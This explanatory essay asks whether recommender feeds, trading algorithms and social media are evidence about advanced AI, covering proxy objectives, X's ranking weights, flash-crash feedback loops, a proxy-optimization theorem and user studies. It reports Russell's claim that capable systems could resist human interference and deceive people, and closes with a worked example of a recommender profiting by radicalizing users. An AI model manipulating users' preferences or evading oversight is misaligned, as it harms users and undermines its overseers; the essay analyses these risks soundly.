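# Recommender systems, trading algorithms and social media as evidence about advanced AI

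## The argument, and what would make today's systems evidence about future ones

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees, such as posts in a social media feed, videos on YouTube or products in an online shop. A trading algorithm decides when to buy or sell securities and how many, usually without a human approving each trade. Both have run at very large scale for well over a decade. Some AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, treat them as evidence about general agents, which are AI systems that can plan and act toward a goal across many kinds of task. They argue that society has already handed some decisions to optimizing software, that this has partly gone badly, and that the same faults will do more damage in stronger systems.

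The argument appeals partly because its cases are real. Discussion of dangerous AI long relied on thought experiments. The best known, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2003, describes a superintelligent robot that turns the world into a paper clip factory. A 2020 Quanta Magazine article compared YouTube's recommender to that story and presented the recommender as proof that misaligned AI had become a problem far sooner than expected. Researchers can measure a system with billions of users, but whether the measurements are evidence about future AI depends on how the systems work and on what an analogy can prove.

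### What the two kinds of system optimize

A platform holds far more items than anyone could look at. For each one, a model predicts from past behaviour how likely the user is to click on it, watch it, comment on it or share it. The program turns these predictions into a score and shows the items that score highest. Such recorded behaviour is usually called engagement, and the method assumes that it is a useful stand-in for what people want, need or value. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) calls that assumption imperfect, because clicks made in quick succession mostly reflect fast emotional reactions. Engagement is an example of a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of what its makers or users care about.

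Optimization happens in several places. In training, software adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions match recorded behaviour. In serving, it picks the items with the highest scores. The company's engineers also test new versions and keep those that raise the company's chosen metrics. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) lists these same places as points where designers can change what a recommender favours. A model that only predicts the next click has no long-term plan for the user, but a firm that keeps whichever version brings people back more often does pursue a longer-term goal, so evidence about the firm and its software together is not automatically evidence about the software alone.

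*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) distinguishes trading programs that merely carry out a fund manager's order from those that follow complicated strategies and adapt them as the market changes. Some look for price differences between markets. High-frequency programs trade on price movements that last milliseconds, and when Bostrom wrote, they accounted for more than half of the shares traded on US markets. A program that executes orders optimizes only in a weak sense, because it applies a rule that a person chose for usually getting a decent price. A strategy tuned on past data to maximize profit optimizes in much the same way as a recommender.

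Profit is close to what the owner of a trading program wants. If such a program does harm, the conflict is usually between the owner and everyone else in the market. With a feed, the conflict may be between the platform and the user, or between both of them and the rest of society. "Misaligned" therefore needs a named party. A system is misaligned with a person or group when it pursues something other than what they want. For example, a feed that keeps a tired person scrolling until two in the morning can be misaligned with that person while doing exactly what its developer wants.

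### Where the argument comes from

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and lead author of a standard AI textbook, made the best-known version of the argument. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he wrote that feed algorithms are designed to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item shown, and argued that they do this partly by changing the users. He then asked readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do.

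Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, argued to a US Senate forum that a machine built to achieve objectives will pursue the one engineers give it even if that objective leaves out something that matters, just as King Midas got exactly the golden touch he asked for. Russell called social media recommenders an "early example" of this failure and noted that they are "very simple algorithms". He said more intelligent systems could block human interference, acquire resources and deceive people about their intentions.

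That last step does not follow from the feeds. The case for expecting AI systems to block interference and acquire resources rests on the reasoning that a capable planner would find both useful for almost any goal. The feeds can support the preceding premise, that competent developers do deploy powerful optimizers with badly chosen objectives. Russell limited the comparison in the same statement. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to imitate human text, so these models may absorb human-like goals that nobody specified, and he judged their risk of manipulating people to be different from that of social media algorithms.

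Bostrom was more cautious. His example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when market prices collapsed very quickly, briefly wiping out a trillion dollars, and then mostly recovered. He called the retelling a digression, because the programs involved were not particularly intelligent and the threat they created was "fundamentally different" from the one his book is about. He still concluded from it that simple programs can produce unexpected effects when they interact, and that a program will keep acting on a sensible assumption after it stops being true. He also credited automation with helping to end the crash, through a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts trading when prices move too far, because human supervisors could not have reacted in time.

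Vendrov and Nixon used the same systems for a different argument, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum that making recommenders serve their users better would be good practice for aligning general AI. The two problems share technical parts, including resisting hostile manipulation, learning what people value from scarce feedback, and communicating with the people the system serves. Testing an idea on a recommender also gives results quickly. They guessed that solving the recommender problem would solve 1–10% of the larger one, and conceded that 0.1% or 90% was also imaginable. Their argument relies on this technical overlap and does not require recommenders to have caused harm, so it is not weakened by a note they added in October 2021, which admitted that the evidence for concrete harms directly attributable to recommenders was "quite weak and speculative". They also warned that methods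 that work on recommenders might fail above some level of capability, after the public had learned to trust them.

Popular versions of the argument carry fewer reservations. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI and said humanity lost. Two years later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a narrower claim. He described feeds as an example of misaligned AI because they are very good at serving people's short-term preferences and exploit something in the brain that overrides their long-term ones. His claim about users could be true whether or not feeds have damaged democracy or mental health, as Harari and his co-writers assert.

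### Three claims

These writers are making at least three claims, and the evidence for one does little for the others.

The *wrong-target claim* is that an optimizer with a poor proxy objective harms the people whose wishes the proxy was meant to represent. Clickbait is the clearest example. Early recommenders favoured whatever drew the most clicks, which Stray and colleagues describe as rewarding catchy titles over good content. This fault can appear even with a single system and a single user.

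The *runaway claim* is that multiple programs, each harmless alone, can drive one another to an outcome that none of their owners wanted, even if each program has a reasonable target. The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of programs. Ten programs form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so testing each program by itself covers a smaller share of what can happen as programs are added.

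The *slow-repair claim* is about how people respond to problems in these systems. Stray and colleagues call current practice "fundamentally reactive", with designers dealing with problems one at a time, often after they have spread. Each repair takes months if not years of user research, new measures and new training data. Designers also tend to notice the problems that affect their own circles. Harari and colleagues hold that everyone knows the downside of social media, and that the downside persists because too many institutions have become entangled with social media. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of a talk by Russell adds that when an algorithm earns a company a lot of money, there is pressure to leave it alone.

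The slow-repair claim depends on the wrong-target claim more than its advocates admit. Institutions that ignore a harm they can see have failed. But if researchers still disagree about whether the harm exists, waiting may be an ordinary response to doubt, and the delay is then much weaker evidence of how the same institutions would treat a clear danger.

### When an analogy is evidence

In an argument by analogy, one thing, the source, resembles another, the target, in known ways. The source has some further feature, so the target probably has it too. Here the source is feeds and trading programs, the target is general agents, and the further feature is one of the faults above.

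The form of an analogical argument does not guarantee that its conclusion is plausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) repeats an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so. Counting resemblances fails because some of them have no bearing on the conclusion, and nobody has found a general rule for picking out those that do.

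In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), which shaped the later debate, Mary Hesse required that the known resemblances be causally connected, in the source, to the feature being carried over, and that there be no compelling reason to deny the same kind of connection in the target. She also ruled out any analogy in which the target is known to lack something essential to how the source works. For example, physicists developed the theory of heat conduction with the help of an analogy to flowing fluid. Fluid is conserved as it flows, so the analogy became unacceptable on Hesse's account once physicists discovered that heat is not conserved.

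Her conditions are a little too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and inferred in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause linking those properties to attraction by points, but it was still a good argument. Paul Bartha's more flexible version, from 2010, requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the further one, which may be causal, statistical or mathematical. It also requires reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference known to break it. For the argument about AI, the connection has to be a causal mechanism, since nobody has a long record of general agents in which to find correlations.

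| Claim | Needed in today's systems | Needed in general agents |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | The proxy objective itself caused the harm | Developers still train on proxies, and greater ability does not close the gap |
| Runaway | One program's action sets off another's strongly enough to grow | Many agents act on one another faster than safeguards respond |
| Slow repair | People could see the harm and fix it, and left it | Similar incentives apply, and lasting damage comes before the repair |

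A difference between the source and target of an analogy can strengthen the inference. The encyclopedia gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which some take as a sign that Mars could support life. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today, but it is the better candidate for life in that period because cold makes life harder to sustain. Russell's argument has the same form, in that if the simple optimizers behind feeds do harm, a smarter one should do more.

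Greater intelligence could widen or narrow the gap between the proxy a system optimizes and what people want. A stronger optimizer finds more ways to raise its score that its designers never thought of, which widens the gap. But a system that understands people well could also give its developers a much better target than a count of clicks. Early recommenders had no access to what a user would say on reflection, whereas a language model can ask. Both effects are plausible, and we can't tell from social media feeds alone which is larger.

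A more radical objection comes from the philosophy of physics. Some physicists study laboratory systems whose equations match those for black holes, and some philosophers hold that a laboratory result can confirm a prediction about the black hole. *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018) argues that it cannot, because the inference works only if the shared equations really describe the black hole, and no experiment on the laboratory system can establish that. A superintelligent agent is similarly out of reach, because nobody has built one. The paper allows that a model may confirm something about its target where researchers can compare the two. For advanced AI they can now do this in part, because chatbots and AI agents are in wide use. Finding a mechanism known from feeds in these systems too would remove one gap in the inference to stronger systems.

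### How far one observation should move a belief

Even a sound analogy can be weak evidence. Its strength depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. By Bayes' theorem, the odds on the hypothesis after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

In an invented example, someone gives a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, to the hypothesis that general agents with proxy objectives will do their users serious harm. They then learn that feeds have done their users serious harm. Suppose this observation had a probability of 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.6 if it is false. The ratio of the two is 1.5, and multiplying the odds by it raises them from 0.25 to 0.375, which is a probability of 27%. If the second figure were 0.1 instead, the ratio would be 9,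 the odds would rise to 2.25 and the probability to 69%. The observation is equally likely under the hypothesis in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how likely it would be if the hypothesis were false.

There are two reasons to put that second figure high. First, feeds might do harm because advertising pays for them, or because people have always liked gossip and quarrels, and neither cause need apply to an agent that books flights or writes code. Second, the examples may have been chosen because they caused trouble. Bostrom's survey of AI in use in 2014 also includes route-finders, spam filters, credit card fraud detection and airline scheduling, which optimize measurable targets too but are rarely cited as warnings. Someone who picks the most troubled cases out of dozens will find trouble whether or not the hypothesis is true.

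More specific observations would be stronger evidence. Engineers might change only a recommender's target and find that the harm falls, or they might find that the harm grows as the recommender gets better at predicting clicks. Either pattern would be odd if the proxy objective were not causing the harm. Such findings would at least establish the mechanism in the source case, which is half of what Bartha asks for.

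If a finding would make a belief more probable, the opposite finding must make it less probable. With the first pair of invented figures, learning that feeds had done no serious harm would lower the probability from 20% to about 6%. Someone is not treating feeds as evidence if they count every bad finding about social media as support for worry about AI but call the reassuring ones irrelevant.

Philosophers disagree about whether analogies belong in this calculation. The facts in an analogy are often already known, and known facts cannot raise a probability a second time. One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Wesley Salmon, is that an analogy helps show that a hypothesis deserves a starting probability high enough to make it worth testing. Franklin, for example, ended his list of resemblances by calling for a test: "Let the experiment be made." Most of what Russell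 and Bostrom wrote about feeds and markets also fits this modest role.

### Loop gain

The runaway claim needs one more quantity. In a feedback loop, the result of an action comes back as a cause of further action. A price falls, some programs sell because it fell, and their selling pushes it down again. Loop gain, written *g*, is the share of a disturbance that one trip round the loop returns. If a first fall *d* brings on a further fall of *gd*, that one brings on *g*²*d*, and so on. For *g* between 0 and 1 the total is

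*d* + *gd* + *g*²*d* + … = *d* / (1 − *g*).

An initial fall of 1% grows to 2% when *g* is 0.5 and to 10% when *g* is 0.9. When *g* is 1, every round adds another 1%, and when *g* is above 1, each round is larger than the one before. In both cases the fall continues until something outside the loop stops it, such as a circuit breaker or a buyer who thinks the price is absurd. The formula treats *g* as constant, which it isn't in a real market, but it shows why the size of the first shock can be a poor guide to the size of the crash.

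The total grows faster as *g* rises. Raising *g* from 0.50 to 0.55 increases the final fall from 2% to 2.2%, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 increases the fall from 10% to 20%. A market can therefore keep adding programs that react to one another and look calm throughout, yet become fragile when the last few are added. Bostrom makes the same point when he warns that new elements can add risks that are not obvious until something goes wrong.

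Algorithms can also lower the loop gain. Gizmodo quotes the sociologist Donald MacKenzie on programs that buy when prices fall and sell when they rise, which should normally dampen price swings. He thought the data then available, though inconclusive, suggested that automated trading if anything reduced volatility. If sellers respond to each 1% fall by pushing prices down another 0.9%, and these buyers offset 0.4 points of that, the loop gain is 0.5 and a 1% shock ends as a 2% fall. If the buyers switch off their machines during the fall, the gain returns to 0.9. The effect therefore depends on how the mixture of programs behaves under stress, which can't be determined by counting the algorithms in a market.

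The speed of a feedback loop matters separately from its gain. At a gain of 0.9, a disturbance needs about 22 trips round the loop to reach nine-tenths of its final size. People have about three weeks to notice and argue about what to do if each trip takes a day, but only about two seconds if each trip takes a tenth of a second.

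## How ranking by engagement departs from what people value

The wrong-target claim is the easiest of the three to examine, because examining it takes only one feed and one user. X (formerly Twitter) is a good first example because it has published parts of its ranking code several times. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that on 13 August 2026 X added the weights it was actually using.

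### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens X's main feed, the software first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code, describes two main sources. One is a store of recent posts from accounts the person follows. The other is a model that uses the person's past behaviour to find other posts likely to suit them.

A model then makes about sixty predictions for every candidate. It estimates how likely this person is to like the post, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it, and how many seconds the person will spend looking at it. The software multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

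score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

Here *p* is usually the predicted probability of an action and *w* is the weight X has given that action. Unwelcome actions, such as reports, have negative weights. The software then adjusts some scores. For example, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a post from an account the person doesn't follow keeps 75%. The software sorts the posts, selects 50, drops any that break its visibility rules and shows 35.

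An invented example shows how much a ranking can depend on the weights. Post A is a friend's holiday photo, and the model gives it a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.005 chance of a comment. Post B is a sneering remark about cyclists, with a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.02 chance of a comment. If a like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 15, B ranks higher, with a score of 0.34 to A's 0.175. If the company cuts the weight of a comment to 2, A ranks higher, with 0.11 to B's 0.08. The posts tie at a weight of 4. The predictions are the same in each case and may be perfectly accurate. The scores also don't depend on whether the people who comment are delighted or furious.

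The weight on reports applies to the predicted chance that a particular viewer will report the post, not to the number of reports it has received. Because reports are very rare, their weight has to be large to have any effect. In August it was −234, compared with 0.5 for a like, and a mistaken claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes.

X therefore does penalize posts that people dislike, but the penalty depends on small differences in probability. With August's weights of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, B would score 0.12 and A 0.075. The weight on "not interested" was then −43.2, so B would lose its lead if the viewer were about 0.1 percentage points more likely to press that button on B than on A. The penalty works only if the model's predictions are precise enough to distinguish such small probabilities, and if enough people press the button instead of scrolling past.

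The behaviour used to train these models also depends partly on what earlier rankings showed people. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* describes MusicLab, an experiment in which participants judged songs by unknown artists from a list ordered by previous downloads. Songs with a few early downloads moved up the list and collected more. The same song could do well in one run and badly in another, and its quality, which the researchers measured separately, was a poor guide to its popularity. Downloads therefore partly reflected a song's place on the list, even though the list was not personalized.

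### How companies change the weights

Twitter published its ranking code in 2023. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, an early reading from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reported that the code weighted a reply the same as 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answers the same as 75. A table of the April 2023 weights from PostEverywhere, which sells social media software, puts an ordinary reply at only 13.5 retweets. A revision may explain the difference, since the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* noted that the file had already changed once since its release.

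In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick describes more recent changes, using an AI model to read each release of the code. The order of a feed depends only on the ratios between weights, so the table gives each weight as a multiple of the weight of a like.

| Predicted action | April 2023 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 27 | 10 | – |
| Copying the link | – | 40 | 28 |
| "Not interested" | −148 | −86 | −79 |
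| Report | −738 | −468 | – |

A penalty can grow in absolute terms while shrinking relative to other weights. X strengthened the penalty for "not interested" four times between August and December 2026, from −43.2 to −55.72, but it also raised the weight of a like from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to about 79. Comparisons with 2023 are even rougher, because X has changed the models that make the predictions as well as the weights.

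Some changes to the ranking are meant to fix problems the ranking caused. A high weight on replies gives people a reason to write posts designed to get replies, and in November X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. X says that predicted replies to a post with the reply label do not count towards its score. Mick thought this rule was probably in force but could not confirm it, because the public code is missing one switch.

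Clickbait led to similar repairs a decade earlier. According to Stray and colleagues, Yahoo and Facebook began to use the time a reader spent on a page before coming back, and Facebook also compared clicks with shares. Most large systems later used models trained on examples people had labelled as clickbait, which worked better than the hand-made measures. Rewarding time in the app instead of clicks may reduce clickbait, but it could also make the app more addictive, which is harder to measure.

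In 2017 and 2018 Facebook altered several of its recommenders to favour "meaningful social interactions", which Stray and colleagues describe as an explicit proxy for well-being. When they wrote in 2021, Facebook had published nothing about the results. That October the Washington Post reported from leaked internal documents that Facebook's ranking began counting each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes in 2017. Facebook's own data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic material. The company lowered the weight of the angry face in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. According to the documents, users then saw less misinformation and were as active as before. This is close to a test of whether changing only the ranking target reduces harm, although the evidence is a newspaper's account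 of a company's internal analysis.

Published weights have limits as evidence. Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) said that an earlier release that year did not offer the transparency they needed to understand how X works. Weights show which actions a company rewards, but finding out which posts its model predicts will provoke those actions requires looking at real feeds.

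### Why an incomplete target can turn harmful

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, optimizing any fixed target that omits something people value eventually leaves them worse off. A company that keeps correcting its ranking weights may simply have made a series of mistakes, but it may also have a problem that no fixed set of weights would solve.

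Their model describes the state of the world with *L* numbers, each measuring something a person values. The person's utility *U* rises whenever any of them rises. A constraint limits which states are possible, so once the limit is reached, raising one number means lowering another. Each number also has a minimum. The person gives a machine a proxy objective that depends on only *J* of these numbers, where *J* is less than *L*, and the machine raises the proxy step by step towards its highest possible value.

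If this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still higher, the machine could lower it slightly, use the room this frees to raise something in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the process would not yet have converged.

That outcome may be tolerable if the omitted attributes' minimum levels are acceptable. The main theorem therefore adds two conditions. The first is that, for any level of utility *u*, the possible states with utility of at least *u* form a compact set. Roughly, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or has utility below *u*. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. Optimizing the proxy then drives utility below *u*, whichever attributes the proxy contains and however the machine optimizes it. Since *u* can be any number, the person can end up worse off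 than at the start by any amount. The first condition typically holds when each further gain in one attribute adds less utility and requires giving up more of the others.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a feed. Its designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four quantities. Their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality.

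Suppose the feed starts with invented values of 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being. Utility, the sum of all four, is 16, and the proxy, the sum of revenue and engagement, is 2. As the software shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, all four values reach 5, which raises the proxy to 10 and utility to 20, the highest possible. Further shifting raises the proxy to its peak of about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are both about 7.07 and the other two have fallen to zero. Utility is then also about 14.1, less than at the start, though someone who watched only the proxy would have seen steady improvement.

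The loss stops there in this example because the limit is on squares, so pushing diversity below zero would free no more room. Losses can be unlimited only if giving up more of the omitted attributes always allows more of the proxy.

Real feeds meet some of the theorem's conditions. A feed has a limited number of places and its user has limited time, so a post that gains a place pushes another out. The sixty predictions in X's formula are about what one person will do with one post, and none measures a community's well-being.

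The condition about endless trading fits less well. A user who gets sick of a feed will eventually use it less, so beyond some point lower satisfaction also means lower engagement. Users can also limit their own losses by closing the app, though no single user can limit the damage to trust between political camps this way. And X keeps revising its proxy, as the changes to its weights show.

Today's feeds are also far from the highest engagement anyone could produce, because they only choose among a few thousand posts that people happened to write. The theorem gives a reason to expect a turning point, but not to think that feeds have passed it. A more capable optimizer with the same fixed target would get closer to that maximum.

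Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that revising the proxy can work. They assume that the machine reduces omitted attributes only when doing so raises the proxy. The person includes in the proxy whatever currently adds most to utility relative to the limited resources it uses, and updates the list as conditions change. Utility rises as long as the machine doesn't change the world too quickly for the person to react, and doesn't hinder the updates. On this account, engineers who keep adjusting a feed are doing the right thing, provided they can see what is missing from the proxy and want to add it.

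### What users say about the posts they get

Whether engagement ranking has already passed the turning point for users is an empirical question. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025) compared what Twitter's ranking showed people with what they said they wanted.

In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person and hid them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants judged all the tweets in random order, reporting what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated how hostile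 the tweet was towards the other side and how it made them feel about their political opponents.

The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the recent ones. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen ranked tweet would be angrier than a randomly chosen recent one about 63% of the time. Partisanship and hostility towards the other side were each higher by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading the ranked tweets, participants felt worse about their political opponents. They also felt more of all four emotions the survey asked about, including happiness.

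The results were mixed on whether people wanted such tweets. They rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the recent ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the ranked political tweets lower than the recent political ones, by 0.18. Under the same bell-curve assumption, people would prefer the ranked tweet in about 52% of random pairs overall and about 45% of political pairs. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so the company clearly gained from a ranking that benefited users only slightly overall and served them worse on politics.

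The researchers then changed the ranking target, selecting the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly twenty that person had judged. Anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility all fell compared with Twitter's ranking. This is better evidence about the proxy than comparing Twitter users with non-users would be, because the people and the pool of tweets stayed the same.

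But the drop in partisanship and hostility came almost entirely from people seeing fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards their own side. Hostility towards their opponents stayed about the same. A feed that gives people what they ask for may therefore please them more while making political debate more one-sided. The pool of tweets was small, and Twitter had already picked about half of it for engagement, so a platform with millions of posts might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome.

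The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's overall user base, and the study covered a single point in time. The algorithm also influenced the comparison feed, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them. If authors had learned to write angrier posts because the ranking rewarded anger, some of that anger would appear in both feeds, and the study would understate the ranking's full effect.

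*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a later study, measured the feeds of 715 American users of X against their broader values. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), each person completed a survey based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic values, which range from humility to hedonism. The researchers then scored the posts in each person's "For You" feed, which the algorithm selects, and "Following" feed, which comes from accounts the person chose. Posts that clashed with a person's values were more likely to appear in the "For You" feed than posts that fitted them.

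In an article that Stuff republished, three of the researchers said the mismatch likely arises because people's replies often go to posts that clash with their values, and X gives replies much more weight than likes. Most of the accounts people follow match their values, and people engage with plenty of posts they agree with, but mainly by liking them. X most strongly promoted posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and demoted posts about caring for others and protecting nature. The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans, which the researchers attributed to Democrats objecting more to the posts they reply to.

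The published weights make this explanation plausible. Slashdot's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that replies made up 6.8% of interactions in the study. For simplicity, we can assume that all the others were likes and that the model's predictions matched these rates. If a reply is worth 10 likes, as in August 2026, replies would then supply about 42% of the total score. If it is worth 27, as in April 2023, they would supply about 66%. Either way, a small and rather untypical part of what people do would strongly influence what they see.

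Stanford HAI makes a stronger claim, that the feed drifts further from what users care about as the algorithm gets better at reading their behaviour. That would be strong evidence against using engagement as a proxy for what people value, but the study can't establish it by comparing two feeds at one level of algorithmic skill. A clash with someone's values also isn't always a harm. A person who cares about tradition may want to read its critics, and Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, said that feeds should not give people only what they agree with.

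Other experiments have let people choose what a feed should prioritise. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports two, with 141 and 250 participants, in which people set weights on Schwartz's values and software reordered their feeds to match. The reordered feeds matched their values and differed substantially from the engagement-driven ones. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults assembled news feeds for an invented person and preferred their own versions to one built to maximise engagement. They considered accuracy and diversity as well as interest. One participant disliked posts that tell people they are wrong, but included some for a reader who wanted to see both sides.

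What people say they want is also a proxy for what they value. Someone may ask for long articles about tax policy and never open one, since answering a survey doesn't commit them to reading anything. The studies show that two reasonable measures of what people want differ, especially over politics, and that a company that optimizes one gets noticeably less of the other. They do not show that stated preferences are the true target and engagement a distorted measure of it.

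### Misaligned with whom?

A critic could accept all these findings and still deny that any algorithm was misaligned, arguing that the software produced the engagement the company asked for, so the fault lies with the company. If that is right, feeds are mainly evidence about business, with little bearing on AI.

Part of the disagreement is over what researchers mean by "AI alignment". Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three meanings in *Position*. Under task reliability, a system is aligned if it does what its developers want. Under social judiciousness, it is misaligned if its outputs create or worsen undesirable trends in society. Under takeover avoidance, which comes from work on highly capable future systems, it is misaligned if it optimizes for undesirable effects in the world. Their examples for social judiciousness include recommenders.

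The term "functional misalignment" uses the social meaning of misalignment. Kristina Lerman proposes it in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* for systems that perform as designed but optimize signals that diverge from what people value. Under her definition, a system can work as designed, which is the critic's main point, and still be at fault. The definition leaves open whether the company chose the wrong signal by mistake or because it was the most profitable.

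Some of the record points to mistakes, in which a company's software did not do quite what the company wanted and so was misaligned with its developer as well as its users. The critic's account leaves this out. According to Engadget, Elon Musk, who owns X, said of its feed, "We know the algorithm is dumb and needs massive improvements". X also found that rewarding replies encouraged people to fish for them, and wrote a rule against it. Facebook set out to promote meaningful interactions but for years gave extra weight to angry reactions, and its users were no less active when it stopped.

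Twitter's ranking of political tweets looks more like a conflict of interest. It kept people on the platform longer while showing them political posts that they wanted less. A company that earns money from attention has little reason to regard that as an error. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a designer who cares about diversity and community well-being but cannot include them in the target. If a company cares only about revenue and its proxy measures revenue well, the proxy omits nothing the company values, so the theorem predicts no loss for the company, however badly its users do.

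The two faults carry over to advanced AI in different ways. A mistaken measure could mislead any developer who trains a system on a proxy, however good the developer's intentions. A conflict of interest carries over only where the developer gains from something that users or society would reject, and making the software more intelligent does not remove it. Jha and colleagues argue that work that serves one meaning of alignment can set back another. Engineers who made a feed better at doing what its owner wants might well get rid of reply-bait, because the owner dislikes it too, but they might also make the feed better at keeping people on the platform with political posts they would rather not see.

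## Whether recommenders learn to change what users want

The studies of Twitter and X compared a feed with what its users wanted at the time. Russell made a stronger claim, that feed algorithms learn to change what users want. In *Human Compatible* he wrote that the way to maximize clicks is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to show people things they like clicking on. An algorithm can keep offering predictable users items they will probably click. Russell thought people with more extreme political views were more predictable in what they click, so an algorithm that maximizes clicks would learn to make its users more extreme. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

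Predictability alone has no value to a platform, since someone who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable. The claim is true only if users click more once the software can predict what to offer them. It also requires a preference shift, meaning a change in what a person wants rather than in what they are offered or know. Suppose a feed shows someone a woodworking channel they had never heard of, and they watch forty of its videos. The person now clicks more, but a log of clicks would look the same whether the feed changed what they wanted or they had liked woodworking all along.

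It also matters why the recommender picked the items that changed people. A recommender has an *incentive* to shift users' preferences if a shift would raise its score. It has *learned a strategy* if training led it to choose some items because they cause such a shift. Its influence is *accidental* if training would have favoured the same items even if they didn't change people. Russell claimed that feeds already in use had learned a strategy.

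### Why the incentive depends on looking ahead

A myopic optimizer picks whatever scores best on the next step and ignores later effects. Engineers train a long-horizon optimizer to maximize the total score over many future steps, usually by reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts its choices according to the rewards that follow them. Later rewards often count for less, so the total is

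*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

Here *r* is the reward at each step, such as a click, and *γ* is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future rewards count. When *γ* is 0, only the first reward counts, so the optimizer is myopic.

In an invented example, moderate users click on 50% of the items that suit them. They click on one other item only 30% of the time, but each showing of it has a 20% chance of converting them to a more extreme outlook. Converted users click on 80% of the items that suit their new outlook. A myopic optimizer, which maximizes only the chance of the next click, never shows moderates the converting item because they are less likely to click on it.

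A long-horizon optimizer compares totals. Leaving the user alone for *T* steps earns 0.5*T* clicks on average. If the software instead shows the converting item until it works, the chance that the user is still a moderate is 1 at the first step, 0.8 at the second, 0.8² at the third and so on. Each step with a moderate earns 0.5 less than a step with a converted user, so the expected total is

0.8*T* − 0.5(1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8ᵀ⁻¹) = 0.8*T* − 2.5(1 − 0.8ᵀ).

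| Steps | Clicks if left alone | Clicks if converted first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 2.96 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 3.62 |
| 30 | 15 | 21.5 |

Converting the user first gets more clicks than leaving the user alone if there are at least seven steps. An optimizer that can give up gains from trying even with five steps left. It shows the converting item once and leaves the user alone if that fails, which gets 2.54 clicks, against 2.5 for never trying. A better planner therefore tries to change the user with fewer steps left than a crude one would need. If there is no fixed last step, converting gets more clicks when *γ* is above about 0.77.

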